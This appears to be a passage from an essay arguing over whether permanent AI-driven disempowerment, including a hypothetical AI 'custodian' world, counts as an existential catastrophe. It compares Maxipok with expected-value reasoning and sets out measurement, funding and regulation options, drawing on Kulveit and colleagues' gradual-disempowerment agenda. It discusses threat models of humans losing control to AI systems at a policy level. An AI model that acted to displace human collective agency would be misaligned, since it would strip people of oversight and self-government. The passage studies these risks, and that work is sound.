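*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it. *x* marks the decision, and *b* marks what would have happened otherwise. The world government gains (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 point by preventing extinction and loses 1 × (100 − 95) = 5 points by making the future worse. Maxipok counts only the gain, so it recommends the world government.

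Suppose that, instead of the world government, a custodian removes the same danger by creating a permanent World C. If World C is worth 60, it isn't an existential catastrophe even at the looser threshold, so Maxipok recommends the custodian, even though this gains 1 point and loses 40. If World C is worth 40, it counts as a catastrophe, and under Maxipok it is no better than extinction. Widening the category to include a World C worth 60 would stop Maxipok from recommending the custodian, but that world would then also rank no better than extinction. A rule that compared expected values would avoid both mistakes.

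*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. Reasonable people could put World C almost anywhere between 9 and 90, so it is the kind of case for which he thought the concept less useful.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the paper, replies that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been without them. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, and little would fall outside the category. This is plausible if a machine economy wastes nearly all the resources that people could have used, but much less so if World C has as many happy people as the alternative.

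Another commenter points out that a narrow goal is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on anything that locks in particular values or ways of making decisions. This is a reason not to put World C in the same category as extinction, at least in a treaty, because governments that already disagree about how much say citizens should have would first have to agree on what people in World C had lost.

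People may also start using the label for ordinary job losses. The path to catastrophe that Chin describes begins when AI displaces workers and ends when people can't afford to survive. Anyone who calls the last step existential may start calling the first step existential too. If an insurer replaces 500 claims clerks with AI, the clerks need income and perhaps help finding other work, but humanity's long-term prospects are unchanged. Repeated warnings of catastrophe about such cases could also make officials less willing to listen when institutions do become hard to change.

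Using a single label for these losses also makes it easy to confuse their remedies. A monthly payment would prevent the hunger in World D, but it wouldn't give people in World C a say. Laws that reserve jobs for people might restore some of the routine and status that people miss in World B, but those workers would gain no leverage if the economy could run without them. A public veto over automated armies would protect collective agency without giving a former surgeon anything to do.

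### Narrower wording

Some of the trouble comes from the word "existential". Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that many catastrophes that count as existential under the broad definition aren't obviously about the existence of anything. She suggests one could reply that they concern the existence of a flourishing future. She keeps the word mainly because other writers already use it.

She also says one could make the category more precise by replacing some of its evaluative language with a description of the cases that seem most important. For example, "permanent loss of collective agency" describes World C but leaves open how bad it is, so political scientists could investigate whether it was happening even if they disagreed about how bad it was. The drawback is that someone with different values may not consider what the description covers a catastrophe.

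A natural compromise is to call permanent loss of collective agency existential and loss of purpose a grave harm. This keeps World A and ordinary unemployment out of the existential category, and it avoids treating uncertain evidence about purpose as evidence about the whole human future. It also fits Sienicki and Sienicki's classification, which counts permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint even if people survive and prosper.

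But the compromise would apply to a World C worth 90, and no definition based on value supports that. Sienicki and Sienicki require the loss to be extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential, so even their definition requires a judgment about its size. Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions rest on values most people don't share. More people value self-government than technological maturity, but many of them would not give self-government 44 per cent of the weight.

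"Permanent disempowerment" would be a more accurate name for the outcome, with "existential" added only when people would also live badly or when the speaker says how much value the loss destroys. A permanent World D deserves the label "existential" on almost any view. A comfortable World C deserves it only if self-government, or the chance to create many more good lives, makes up a very large part of what matters. People who believe this can reasonably call World C existential, but they can't expect everyone who accepts their predictions to agree.

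### What gets funded, measured and regulated

A broader category gives officials different things to do. Roughly, the options are these:

| What counts as existential | What to measure | What to fund | What to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Dangerous abilities of AI systems | Alignment and biosecurity | Testing and release of AI systems |
| Also permanent loss of collective agency | How far people can still change institutions | Better democratic processes, and practice at running services without AI | Automated forces, and decisions that nobody can reverse |
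| Also loss of work or purpose | Employment and distress | Jobs, training and community life | Automation of particular jobs |

Current policy is closest to the first row. Neither the European code of practice for general-purpose AI nor Apollo Research's playbook tracks gradual disempowerment. Regulators who relied on these documents alone could do everything their job required without checking whether voters still influenced the government.

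Kulveit and colleagues set out a research agenda for the second row. They would measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and the share of popular content that machines create. They would also test how well AI systems can influence people's emotions or invent new ideologies, since most evaluations focus on science and technical tasks. One of their priorities is to find the tipping points beyond which human influence becomes critically weak.

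Their proposals for regulation include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would help pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They would also fund faster and more representative democratic processes, and tools for forecasting and bargaining. There would be little reason to fund any of this from a budget reserved for preventing extinction, except where it also made extinction less likely.

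Chin recommends providing for the people whom machines replace, which would help most against World D. A government could do this perfectly and still end up in World C, so it would need to measure income and influence separately.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes setting priorities without first settling what deserves the label, by working on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Even if World C is worth 90, the loss would be a hundred times that threshold, so a funder who cares only about welfare and one who values self-government could both support work to prevent it. But a great many problems would pass such a low threshold, so funders would still have to compare how large the problems are, how many people already work on them and what extra money would achieve.

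The paper's policy suggestions include spreading power among the institutions that govern advanced AI, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them. MacAskill similarly recommends explicitly temporary commitments and work to prevent an AI-enabled autocracy. An expiry clause for the custodian would end its authority after, say, twenty years unless voters extended it. The clause would be worth having whether World C is worth 9 or 90, because it reduces the risk that a mistake becomes permanent. It would work only if voters could still run the country without the custodian and the army obeyed a vote not to extend its authority.
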